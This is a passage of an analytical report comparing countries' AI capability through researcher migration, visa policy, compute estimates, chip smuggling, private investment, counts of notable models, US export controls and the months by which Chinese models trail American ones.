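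DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labeled data and 17 handled business and compliance. This frontier model therefore took about 150 technical people, a tiny fraction of the Chinese-trained researchers by any count. A shortage of people was probably not what held the company back.

### Countries that train more researchers than they keep

India's large supply of graduates has not made it a leading base for elite AI research. The AI Index counts 50,460 AI authors and inventors there, more than in any other country it covers except the United States, but India also had the largest net outflow in 2025. Ma and Yang found that its share of elite researchers had fallen by two points since 2022, and no Indian institution reached their top 30 in either year they compared. India does much better in the wider AI workforce, which includes engineers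 who never publish. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), which uses public career profiles to track the movement of AI workers between April 2024 and September 2025, describes the competition as a "US-India duopoly in volume".

Europe has retained 60% of the elite researchers who took their first degrees there. ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford both dropped out of Ma and Yang's ranking of institutions, while universities in smaller Asian countries rose. KAIST climbed twelve places to third, the National University of Singapore went from 25th to 13th, and Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, went from 29th to 16th.

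Switzerland and Singapore lead the AI Index's per capita ranking of AI authors and inventors, with about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States. Neither country has produced a leading frontier model.

### Whether moving makes researchers more productive

Counting researchers means assuming that a researcher is equally valuable wherever they work. Comparing migrants with people who stayed at home can't test that assumption, because the most able and ambitious people are more likely to move. Economists have looked for other ways to test it.

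In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, to measure ability before migration. They followed the careers of 4,711 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point on the contest's 42-point scale was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. But contestants from low-income countries published 34% less than contestants with the same scores from rich countries, and their work received 56% fewer citations.

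Agarwal and Gaule, with Ina Ganguli and Geoff Smith, studied migration in *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science* (2023). Medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, after allowing for their olympiad results. The paper estimates that removing the financial obstacles to studying abroad could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42%.

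The sixfold figure is the top of a range, and part of it probably reflects selection, since a score at 17 doesn't measure ambition and American universities choose among applicants on other grounds. But selection alone would have to be very strong to produce a gap that large. Mathematicians need little equipment, so any real gain from moving must come mostly from colleagues, funding and time for research. AI researchers would also gain access to chips. In the Cobb-Douglas calculation with equal weights, one more researcher adds about three times as much research output in the United States as in China, because researchers in the United States have more compute each.

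The American lottery for H-1B visas provides a cleaner experiment. Companies hire most foreign graduates on these visas, and Congress limits new ones to 85,000 a year. When employers apply for more than that, the government chooses among the applications at random. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen, 2022) compares companies that won and lost in the lotteries for 2006 and 2007. Winning a visa had no significant effect on a company's patents, and the confidence intervals generally ruled out even moderate gains. Visa holders largely took the place of other workers the company would have employed.

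Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner found the opposite for start-ups in *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (2022). Start-ups with a higher win rate in the visa lottery were more likely to raise further funding, go public or be acquired, and obtain patents. The two results are compatible if most visas go to workers in ordinary technical jobs, who are easy to replace, and only a few go to people with scarce skills. The lotteries therefore provide little evidence about elite AI researchers, who are a very small part of the program.

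*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Britta Glennon, 2024) finds that multinational companies hired about 0.4 people at their foreign offices for every rejected visa, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. Canada, India and China gained the most. A restriction can move research to another country while the American company keeps it, which makes it hard to decide which country's capability has changed.

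Effects on a whole country's research are harder to measure, and the best evidence is historical. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied Jewish chemists whom the Nazis had driven out of German universities. American patents rose by 31% in the fields of the chemists who came to the United States, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Much of the increase came from Americans who entered those fields after the émigrés arrived. If AI works in the same way, a country that attracts a leading researcher gains more than that person's own output.

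Chinese-trained researchers working abroad make up about 18% of the world's elite researchers. If they all worked in the United States and all returned to China, the American lead in research output would fall from a factor of 2.4 to 1.4, based on the earlier estimates with equal weights on researchers and compute. The United States would still be ahead even in this extreme case, and the actual effect would be smaller because some of these researchers work in other countries and few are leaving.

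### Visa policy since 2025

In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they bring in from abroad. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026 (Weaver, 2026, *Judge strikes down $100K H1-B visa fee*). In August, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed replacing it with a $103,265 fee for every application that counts toward the annual cap, including those for workers with advanced American degrees. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) reported in September that the administration had also renewed the $100,000 entry fee and added further restrictions.

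Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the cap, so the proposed fee would fall on companies. It would matter little to large AI laboratories, which have reportedly offered some researchers signing bonuses a thousand times as large. In *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports the department's own estimate that the fee would paralyze 76% of small businesses. He also reports a Wharton economist's warning that it could push jobs overseas, as Glennon found earlier restrictions did. The fee would therefore tend to concentrate foreign researchers in the richest companies.

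Doctoral students matter more for the long-term supply of researchers, and the main restriction on them dates from 2020, when Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. Ma has urged the government to repeal that order, arguing that American progress in AI depends heavily on Chinese talent, according to 凤凰网. Student policy has also been unpredictable. In May 2025, the State Department announced it would aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas, and in August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

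Nobody has yet measured how these changes affect AI researchers. American net inflow in the AI Index began falling after 2022, well before the first H-1B fee, so the fee can't explain the whole decline. Ma and Yang think more Chinese researchers stay at home partly because visas are harder to get and partly because China's AI industry offers good jobs, but their data cannot separate the two causes. Ma pointed to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot and to their pay, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Stan notes that Chinese AI and chip companies also give their engineers shares to keep them. If jobs are the main reason, easier American visas would reverse only part of the drop in arrivals.

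China has tried to attract foreigners as well as keep its own graduates. Its K visa, which opened in October 2025, lets young foreign graduates in science and technology enter without a job offer, and the government also offers large research grants. Carnegie's figures show that China had very few foreign-trained elite researchers, and news reports in October 2026 used the figures to argue that these efforts had largely failed. But the figures describe authors who submitted their papers in May 2025, before the K visa or the first H-1B fee existed. NeurIPS 2026 is the earliest conference whose authors could show an effect of either policy.

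## Compute, money and models compared across countries

The calculations so far used Epoch AI's October 2026 estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. Epoch AI based these estimates mostly on customs records.

### How customs records locate chips

何 explains that the method depends on Taiwan, where factories package almost all advanced AI chips by joining each processor to its memory. When a finished chip leaves Taiwan, its customs declaration gives its destination. Many chips go first to factories elsewhere that build them into servers, so an analyst also needs those countries' records to trace where the servers end up. Epoch AI adds the chips that China makes for itself.

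Trade records are only as accurate as the declarations they are based on. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion. Smuggling would produce this kind of mismatch, and the Malaysian figures alone leave out about five-sixths of the trade China recorded.

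Customs records also contain little information about who owns or uses the chips. Epoch AI tracks ownership using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about half the share in the customs estimate. Smuggling probably explains much of the gap, because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s in its median estimate. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, so adding the smuggled chips raises China's share to a little over 8%.

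Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centers abroad, which is generally legal under American rules, according to Epoch AI. A count of the chips inside China does not include this compute.

Another estimate adds up the capacity of known AI supercomputers. Haag reports that the United States had 74% of this capacity, China 14% and the European Union 4.8%. But the monthly figures published with Haag's note, in the Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025), add up to 64% for the United States and 21% for China in July 2025. Neither set of shares is precise, because the sample covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and China keeps much of its computing secret. The American lead over China is 3 to 1 in the monthly figures, 5 to 1 in Haag's text and 7 to 1 in the customs estimate.

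### How much of the compute frontier laboratories use

Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) covers the AI industry from materials to finished models, and separates where an activity takes place from where the company behind it has its headquarters. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place there. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its own companies and four on its soil. Liu and Turobov add that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company behind it gives a government control.

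Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their location. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024, and they also run data centers outside the United States.

Most of this compute does not go to frontier laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Anthropic more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google had about four million, but its DeepMind laboratory probably used less than half. Meta owned 2.3 million and used many of them to choose which posts and advertisements its users see. Cloud customers and smaller developers used much of the remaining global supply.

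These estimates suggest how much compute a country needs to host a frontier laboratory. At the end of 2025, the leading laboratories each had roughly one to two million H100-equivalents, or 5% to 10% of all the AI compute sold. China had about two million in total, little more than OpenAI alone, and several developers had to share them. If the European Union's share of all AI chips matches its 4.8% share of known supercomputers, its 27 countries together had about as much compute as Anthropic.

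A country with 1% of the world's compute would have had about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Its laboratories could train good models but could not run experiments on the leaders' scale, however talented their staff. A laboratory with enough money can rent chips, including from abroad. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centers and part of another.

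Electricity is the exception to the American advantage in infrastructure. Haag reports that China had about 3,200 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, against 1,293 in the United States, and added more than 15 times as much new capacity as the United States did that year. Power could therefore limit American data centers sooner than Chinese ones, though China needs chips to use its extra power for AI.

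### Private investment and what it leaves out

Stanford's AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The ratio for 2013 to 2024 was only 3.9 to 1, with totals of $470.9 billion and $119.3 billion, according to Federal Reserve data taken from an earlier edition of the index. American companies raised about 60% as much in 2025 as in the previous 12 years combined.

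The Chinese figure omits much state funding. Haag cites research showing that Chinese local governments invested $912 billion through their own venture capital funds over about a decade, including about $184 billion in nearly 10,000 AI-related firms. Adding the $184 billion to China's private total would cut the American lead for 2013 to 2024 from 3.9 times to 1.6 times. This probably overcorrects, since "AI-related" is a broad label and some firms may have raised state and private money in the same funding round.

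State money may also buy less usable computing capacity. Haag describes Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity stood idle. Officials and companies had built data centers that fell short of industry standards, often in rural areas where power was cheap but connections were too slow to serve users.

The American total leaves out even more, because it counts what investors put into AI companies but not what large companies spend on their own data centers. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, led by the largest American cloud companies. Chinese technology companies also build data centers from their own revenue, but on a smaller scale.

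The ratio also depends on the data source. In Haag's table of OECD figures, AI start-ups received $598 billion in venture capital in the United States and $276 billion in China from 2012 to 2024, or 2.2 to 1. Among start-ups that supply AI compute, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1. China has invested in this field for years, so a lack of funds cannot explain its shortage of chips.

Every other country is far behind the United States. Between 2013 and 2024, the United Kingdom attracted $28.2 billion of private AI investment, about 6% of the American total, and France attracted $11.1 billion, about 2%.

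### Counting models

The AI Index also counts "notable" models, using Epoch AI's database of models that set a benchmark record, attract many citations, reach many users or have historical importance. It counted 50 from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, up from 40 and 15 in 2024. MeriTalk, an American trade publication, reported that the index showed China leading in research publications, citations and patents, while the United States still produced more top-tier models.

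A count of notable models gives a small, influential model the same weight as the world's most capable one. Poleg instead adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database, splitting it equally when a model comes from several countries. The United States and China account for almost all of this compute. But developers rarely disclose training compute, so the total leaves out many models, and the estimates for the rest are uncertain.

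The counts also depend on which country gets the credit. Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, but it belongs to an American company. If Britain received credit for DeepMind's share of the Gemini models, it would look like a leading AI country. The index credited no notable model to Britain in 2024, so Britain's weak record in such counts is poor evidence of how good its researchers are.

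### A comparison of twelve countries

The following table compares countries by notable models, school results, compute and private investment. The first compute column is each country's share of known AI supercomputers in July 2025. The second is an index of cloud computing capacity from Haag's note, which covers more countries but is not specific to AI. Investment is the total for 2013 to 2024, and the models are those the AI Index listed for 2023 and 2024.

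| Country | PISA mathematics | AI supercomputers | Cloud capacity | Investment ($ billion) | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 463 | 64% | 100 | 470.9 | 101 |
| China | 612 (B-S-J-Z) | 21% | 35.1 | 119.3 | 30 |
| France | 474* | 0.9% | 7.1 | 11.1 | 11 |
| Canada | 497* | – | 9.5 | 15.3 | 5 |
| Germany | 475* | 1.5% | 16.0 | 13.3 | 5 |
| Israel | 458* | – | – | – | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 488 | 0.5% | 17.7 | 28.2 | 4 |
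| Singapore | 563 | – | – | – | 3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 431* | – | – | – | 3 |
| South Korea | 522 | – | – | – | 2 or fewer |
| Japan | 525 | 1.1% | 8.8 | 5.9 | 2 or fewer |
| India | – | – | 6.1 | 11.3 | 2 or fewer |

Scores with an asterisk come from PISA 2022, and the others from PISA 2025. A dash means there is no comparable figure. The table has no column for elite researchers, but China and the United States are the top two employers of them, with a combined 75%.

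Six countries have a figure for AI supercomputers, and the rank correlation between their supercomputers and their models is 0.71. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. The order by supercomputers is United States, China, Germany, Japan, France, United Kingdom. The order by models is United States, China, France, Germany, United Kingdom, Japan. The differences in rank are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 10) / (6 × 35), or 0.71.

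The same method, adjusted for ties, gives these results:

| Compared with notable models | Countries | Rank correlation | Without the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers | 6 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Cloud capacity | 8 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Private investment | 8 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| PISA mathematics | 11 | −0.23 | −0.54 |

Among the eight countries, those with more compute and money tend to have more AI models, but those with higher school scores do not. None of these correlations is statistically significant. With eight countries, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.74 or below −0.74 about one time in twenty.

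The positive correlations also depend almost entirely on the United States and China. Without them, compute and investment barely help to predict which countries produce more notable models. France has less cloud capacity and less investment than Britain, Canada or Germany, but more than twice as many notable models as any of them. One possible reason is that compute matters mainly above a threshold that only the United States and China have passed. Another is that the number of notable models is a poor measure of frontier capability, particularly for countries that build few of them.

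The table cannot be used to separate the effects of compute and money either, because the rank correlation between cloud capacity and investment is 0.88. Countries that rank high on one usually rank high on the other. With only 12 countries and four overlapping explanations, a statistical model could fit the data with many different weightings of those explanations.

The negative correlation for PISA mostly reflects Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which have high scores and few models, so it does not mean that good schools hold AI back. Leaving out China alone, whose score covers four rich jurisdictions, moves the correlation from −0.23 to −0.55. The comparison does rule out the claim that average mathematics scores are enough to predict which countries build leading models.

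Individual countries are more informative where they have plenty of one input and little of another.

### Talent with little compute

France has a strong tradition in mathematics and a well-known AI company, Mistral, which three French researchers founded in Paris in 2023 after working for Google DeepMind and Meta. In December 2025 Mistral released Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters. The company said it ranked sixth among open-weight models on LMArena, a website where users vote on anonymous answers. The leading open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones, and Mistral was further behind than its Chinese competitors. It has since released a larger model.

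Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. OpenAI's total at the time was more than 500 times as large, although OpenAI divided its chips among many experiments, training runs and users. Money explains much of the difference. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, then a record for a European AI company. That would pay for about seven weeks of Anthropic's agreed spending on xAI's data centers.

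France is trying to close the gap. Epoch AI lists a planned one-gigawatt campus there, which French and Emirati investors would finance and Mistral would use. It estimates that the campus will have a capacity of about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2028, less than OpenAI had in 2025. France is the best evidence in this comparison that a small group of excellent researchers can build competitive models with limited compute, but also that this has not been enough to lead.

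Canada contributed more to the science behind modern AI than you would guess from its current models. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto helped start the neural network boom in 2012. Google bought Hinton's company the next year, and one of his students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. Canada's leading developer of language models is Cohere, whose co-founder Aidan Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. In March 2025 Cohere released Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters that runs on two chips. Cohere sells to businesses that want to keep their data private, and it has mostly avoided competing directly with the largest models.

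Haag reports that Canada has gaps in its AI-specific infrastructure. Its cloud capacity is about a tenth of the American level, roughly in line with its population, but a frontier laboratory needs as many chips in a small country as in a large one. Canadian researchers can also work in California without moving far from home, and the laboratories there pay much more.

Israel has lost less of its talent abroad but has sold many of its companies. Nvidia bought the Israeli network equipment maker Mellanox for about $7 billion, and Israel now has one of Nvidia's largest research centers outside the United States. Mellanox's technology connects the chips in many of the world's AI data centers, so Israeli engineers contribute to frontier AI through work that is not included in a count of Israeli models. AI21 Labs, the country's best-known language-model developer, released Jamba 1.5 Large in August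 2024. The model combined the transformer with a design that needs less computation to handle long documents, but it did not match the best American models then available.

India has the largest gap between the number of people it trains and the number of models it builds. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, two of the eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper, took their first degrees in India, moved to the United States for graduate study and then worked for Google. In a count of models, the transformer is credited to an American company.

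India's own developers started late and with few chips. In May 2025 the start-up Sarvam AI released a model built on one of Mistral's. In February 2026 it released two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 as having 2.8 trillion. The difference gives an idea of the resources behind each model, though parameter counts do not measure ability. India attracted about as much private AI investment as France between 2013 and 2024, although its population is more than 20 times as large.

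India may get a much larger supply of chips. Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, plans a one-gigawatt data center that Epoch AI estimates would hold the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips. If Reliance builds it and Indian developers can afford to use it, India will be a test of whether compute alone can keep researchers at home.

### Compute and money with few home-trained researchers

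The United Arab Emirates has oil wealth, cheap energy and about ten million inhabitants, most of them foreigners. Its government founded the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which in September 2023 released Falcon 180B, one of the strongest open-weight models of the time. The institute rated it close to Google's PaLM 2 and behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The UAE bought both the expertise and the compute that Falcon needed. The institute trained the model on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon, so a count of chips on Emirati territory would have missed them. The paper on Falcon's training data has several authors from LightOn, a company in Paris. With enough money, a country could bring together foreign researchers and chips and come within a year of the frontier.

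The AI Index credited three notable models to the UAE in 2023 and none in 2024. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At a factor of three, matching the leaders costs nine times as much after two years, and a government program without large revenue from customers has trouble keeping up. Researchers in the UAE also had fewer experienced colleagues than those in California or Beijing, but the case does not show whether the shortage of money or of experienced people mattered more.

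The UAE now plans to have far more compute. Epoch AI lists a campus in Abu Dhabi that could reach five gigawatts in 2030, and very roughly estimates that it would hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, as much compute as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. An Emirati company, G42, would build the campus, and American companies would help operate it. OpenAI would be a main user of the first stages, so most of the chips would serve American models. Who owns and uses compute matters more to national AI capability than where it is located, so the campus would not necessarily make the UAE one of the leading AI countries by 2030. The American government also decides how many advanced chips the country may import.

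### High test scores and few leading models

Japan has excellent schools, a large economy and long experience with supercomputers. In November 2020, its machines among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had 89% of the combined capacity of the American ones, according to Federal Reserve figures. Most of Japan's capacity came from one machine, Fugaku, built mainly for scientific simulation. By November 2023 that ratio had fallen to 18%. In 2025, Japan's AI supercomputer capacity was less than a fiftieth of America's. Epoch AI attributes the decline of traditional supercomputing countries mainly to the rise of large technology companies, most of them American.

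The difference predates AI. According to Haag's note, investment in computing equipment, software and databases grew tenfold in the United States between 1995 and 2020, but only twofold in Japan. Japan therefore had few companies with large data centers when AI began to require them.

Japanese developers mostly build smaller models. In October 2025 the telecommunications company NTT released tsuzumi 2, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a single chip and specializes in Japanese. Japan has capital for AI, but much of it goes abroad. In 2025 the Tokyo investment company SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI, almost seven times the private investment that Japanese AI companies received between 2013 and 2024.

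Singapore has the highest PISA mathematics score of any country and two universities among the leading employers of elite AI researchers. Its main public language model, SEA-LION, specializes in the languages of Southeast Asia. In 2023 the government announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for the program, a small fraction of what a frontier laboratory spends on compute in a month. The developers did not try to train a frontier model from scratch, and in November 2025 they released a version built on one of Alibaba's models. For a city of six million, adapting other countries' models is probably a better use of researchers than competing with them.

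Estonia, which also scores well in PISA, has fewer people than many large cities. It has founded successful software companies, but none of its laboratories is trying to build a frontier model. Local demand and capital would be too small to pay for one even if its school system were perfect.

In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams, including LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to develop national models, aiming for 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones. It supplied chips and data and planned to drop the weakest teams in stages. South Korea had at most two notable models in 2023 and 2024 but placed third in the AI Index for 2025, though well behind the United States and China.

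Government money and chips explain South Korea's rise in 2025 better than its schools, which did not suddenly improve that year. But the money and chips produced results quickly because the country already had skilled engineers and large technology companies. Nvidia has agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea, and Epoch AI lists a planned three-gigawatt site there, with a rough estimate of five million H100-equivalents. South Korea will be a good test of what compute adds in a country with good schools and strong universities.

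### Why other rich countries fall behind

Haag compares advanced economies and finds several shortages. The United States has more than four times the computing capacity of the next country in the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, though the gap shrinks after adjusting for population or the size of the economy. In 2024 the United States added 5.8 gigawatts of data center capacity, while the European Union added 1.6 and Britain 0.2. European companies have trouble raising money from investors and face high electricity prices. Most advanced economies also report a shortage of workers with AI skills.

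Haag's sources are largely surveys and national reports about businesses that want to use AI, so they do not show what stopped a particular laboratory from building a frontier model. The shortages also make one another worse. A researcher in Paris or Toronto who wants to run large experiments has a reason to move to California, and investors have less reason to fund a laboratory whose best staff may leave.

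Dependence on foreign developers became a practical problem in June 2026 when, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

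Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, share compute with their neighbors, keep training specialists and run open-weight models on their own chips. Running open-weight models requires far less compute than training a frontier model. But the strongest ones now come from China, so a country that uses them may replace one foreign supplier with another.

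## China under chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the chips that Chinese companies can buy, while China's share of the world's elite AI researchers has grown. Chinese models should have fallen further behind if compute matters most, and caught up if talent does.

Chip export controls on China are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether talent or compute matters more, though a messy one. No one can observe how China would have done without the controls, the US government changed the rules almost every year, and Chinese companies stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips to get around the restrictions.

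### How the rules changed

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips. |
| October 2023 | The United States extends the restrictions to the A800 and H800. Nvidia replaces them with the much slower H20. |
| December 2024 | The United States restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory, which leading AI chips need. |
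| April 2025 | The United States requires a license for the H20. |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction. Chinese regulators later ban purchases of the chip. |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China. |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review H200 exports case by case, and limits their volume. |

The controls were mild in their first year. Until late 2023, Chinese laboratories could buy the nearly first-rate H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighboring chips more slowly. The controls were tightest in the spring of 2025, when even the H20 needed a license. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July of that year.

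China caused part of the shortage itself. According to the American think tank IFP, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. Any estimate of the effect of the American controls will also include the effect of this ban.

The 2026 rule could matter more than all the earlier changes because it permits sales of the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. That many chips would also exceed China's stock of about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But the rule does not guarantee deliveries, and Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that its effect on legal shipments was uncertain. The rule did not cover Nvidia's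 newer Blackwell chips, and the United States still restricts sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

### What China can make and smuggle

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so the gap in compute is far wider than the gap in the number of chips. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

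The main bottleneck is memory. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its processor, or the processor sits idle for lack of data. Chinese factories make enough of it for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and about 510,000, a third of the total, depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

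Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, based partly on satellite images. That capacity is 7% of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would therefore have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Smuggling has brought China much more compute than Horinger holds. Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all China's AI compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways. One starts from indictments and press investigations and assumes that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, which gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the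 number of black-market sellers by their typical sales and gives 700,000. The agreement between the two is only mildly reassuring, since both rely on guesses about undetected smuggling.

### How far behind Chinese models are

To calculate the capability lag on a given day, Epoch AI finds the best Chinese model released so far and counts the time since the best American model was last at or below its level. Scores within one point of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index count as equal. On December 11, 2025, for instance, China's highest-scoring model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level by more than one point on April 16, with 146.8, so the lag was almost eight months.

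From 2023 through 2025, Chinese models lagged leading US models by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. Because the lag grows daily until a better Chinese model appears, an average over many months is more informative than a figure from the week of a launch, which makes the lag look short.

Epoch AI made a similar calculation for open-weight models in early 2026. The two lags are close because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April, and covers another Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, calculates the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indices.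 *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cyberattack skills.

| Chinese or open-weight model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model, 2023–2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average |
| Best open-weight model, January–May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 |
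| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests that DeepSeek reported | 2 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | AISI's simulated cyberattacks | about 4 |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because both models were near the maximum score. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Unpublished tests are better evidence because developers cannot prepare a model for questions they have never seen. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the scores.

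Kimi K3 is an even clearer case. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it beat every American model on a web design leaderboard but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, where some American models came close to 90%. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives agent tasks and short coding problems 58% of the weight in its index, according to scaling01, and these are Kimi K3's strengths.

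Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models from the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and this allowance for statistical noise shortens the lag. The average gap over the same months was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so a rise of 8 points takes about seven months, not four. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a gap of about the same size.

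Percentages are the least useful way to express the gap. Stanford's AI Index reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026 on the Arena leaderboard, formerly LMArena. Ratings there were around 1,500, so the lead was about 40 points, which means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, that preference rate would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a 6% gap for June, down from 9% in May, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave 3% in October. These figures may have the same problem.

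All these figures compare released models. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before its announcement, and scaling01 thinks that longer safety testing in American laboratories could add another month to the true lag. China may also need more than five months to match today's best American model, even if the current lag is five months. Scaling01 extended the trend lines and estimated that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

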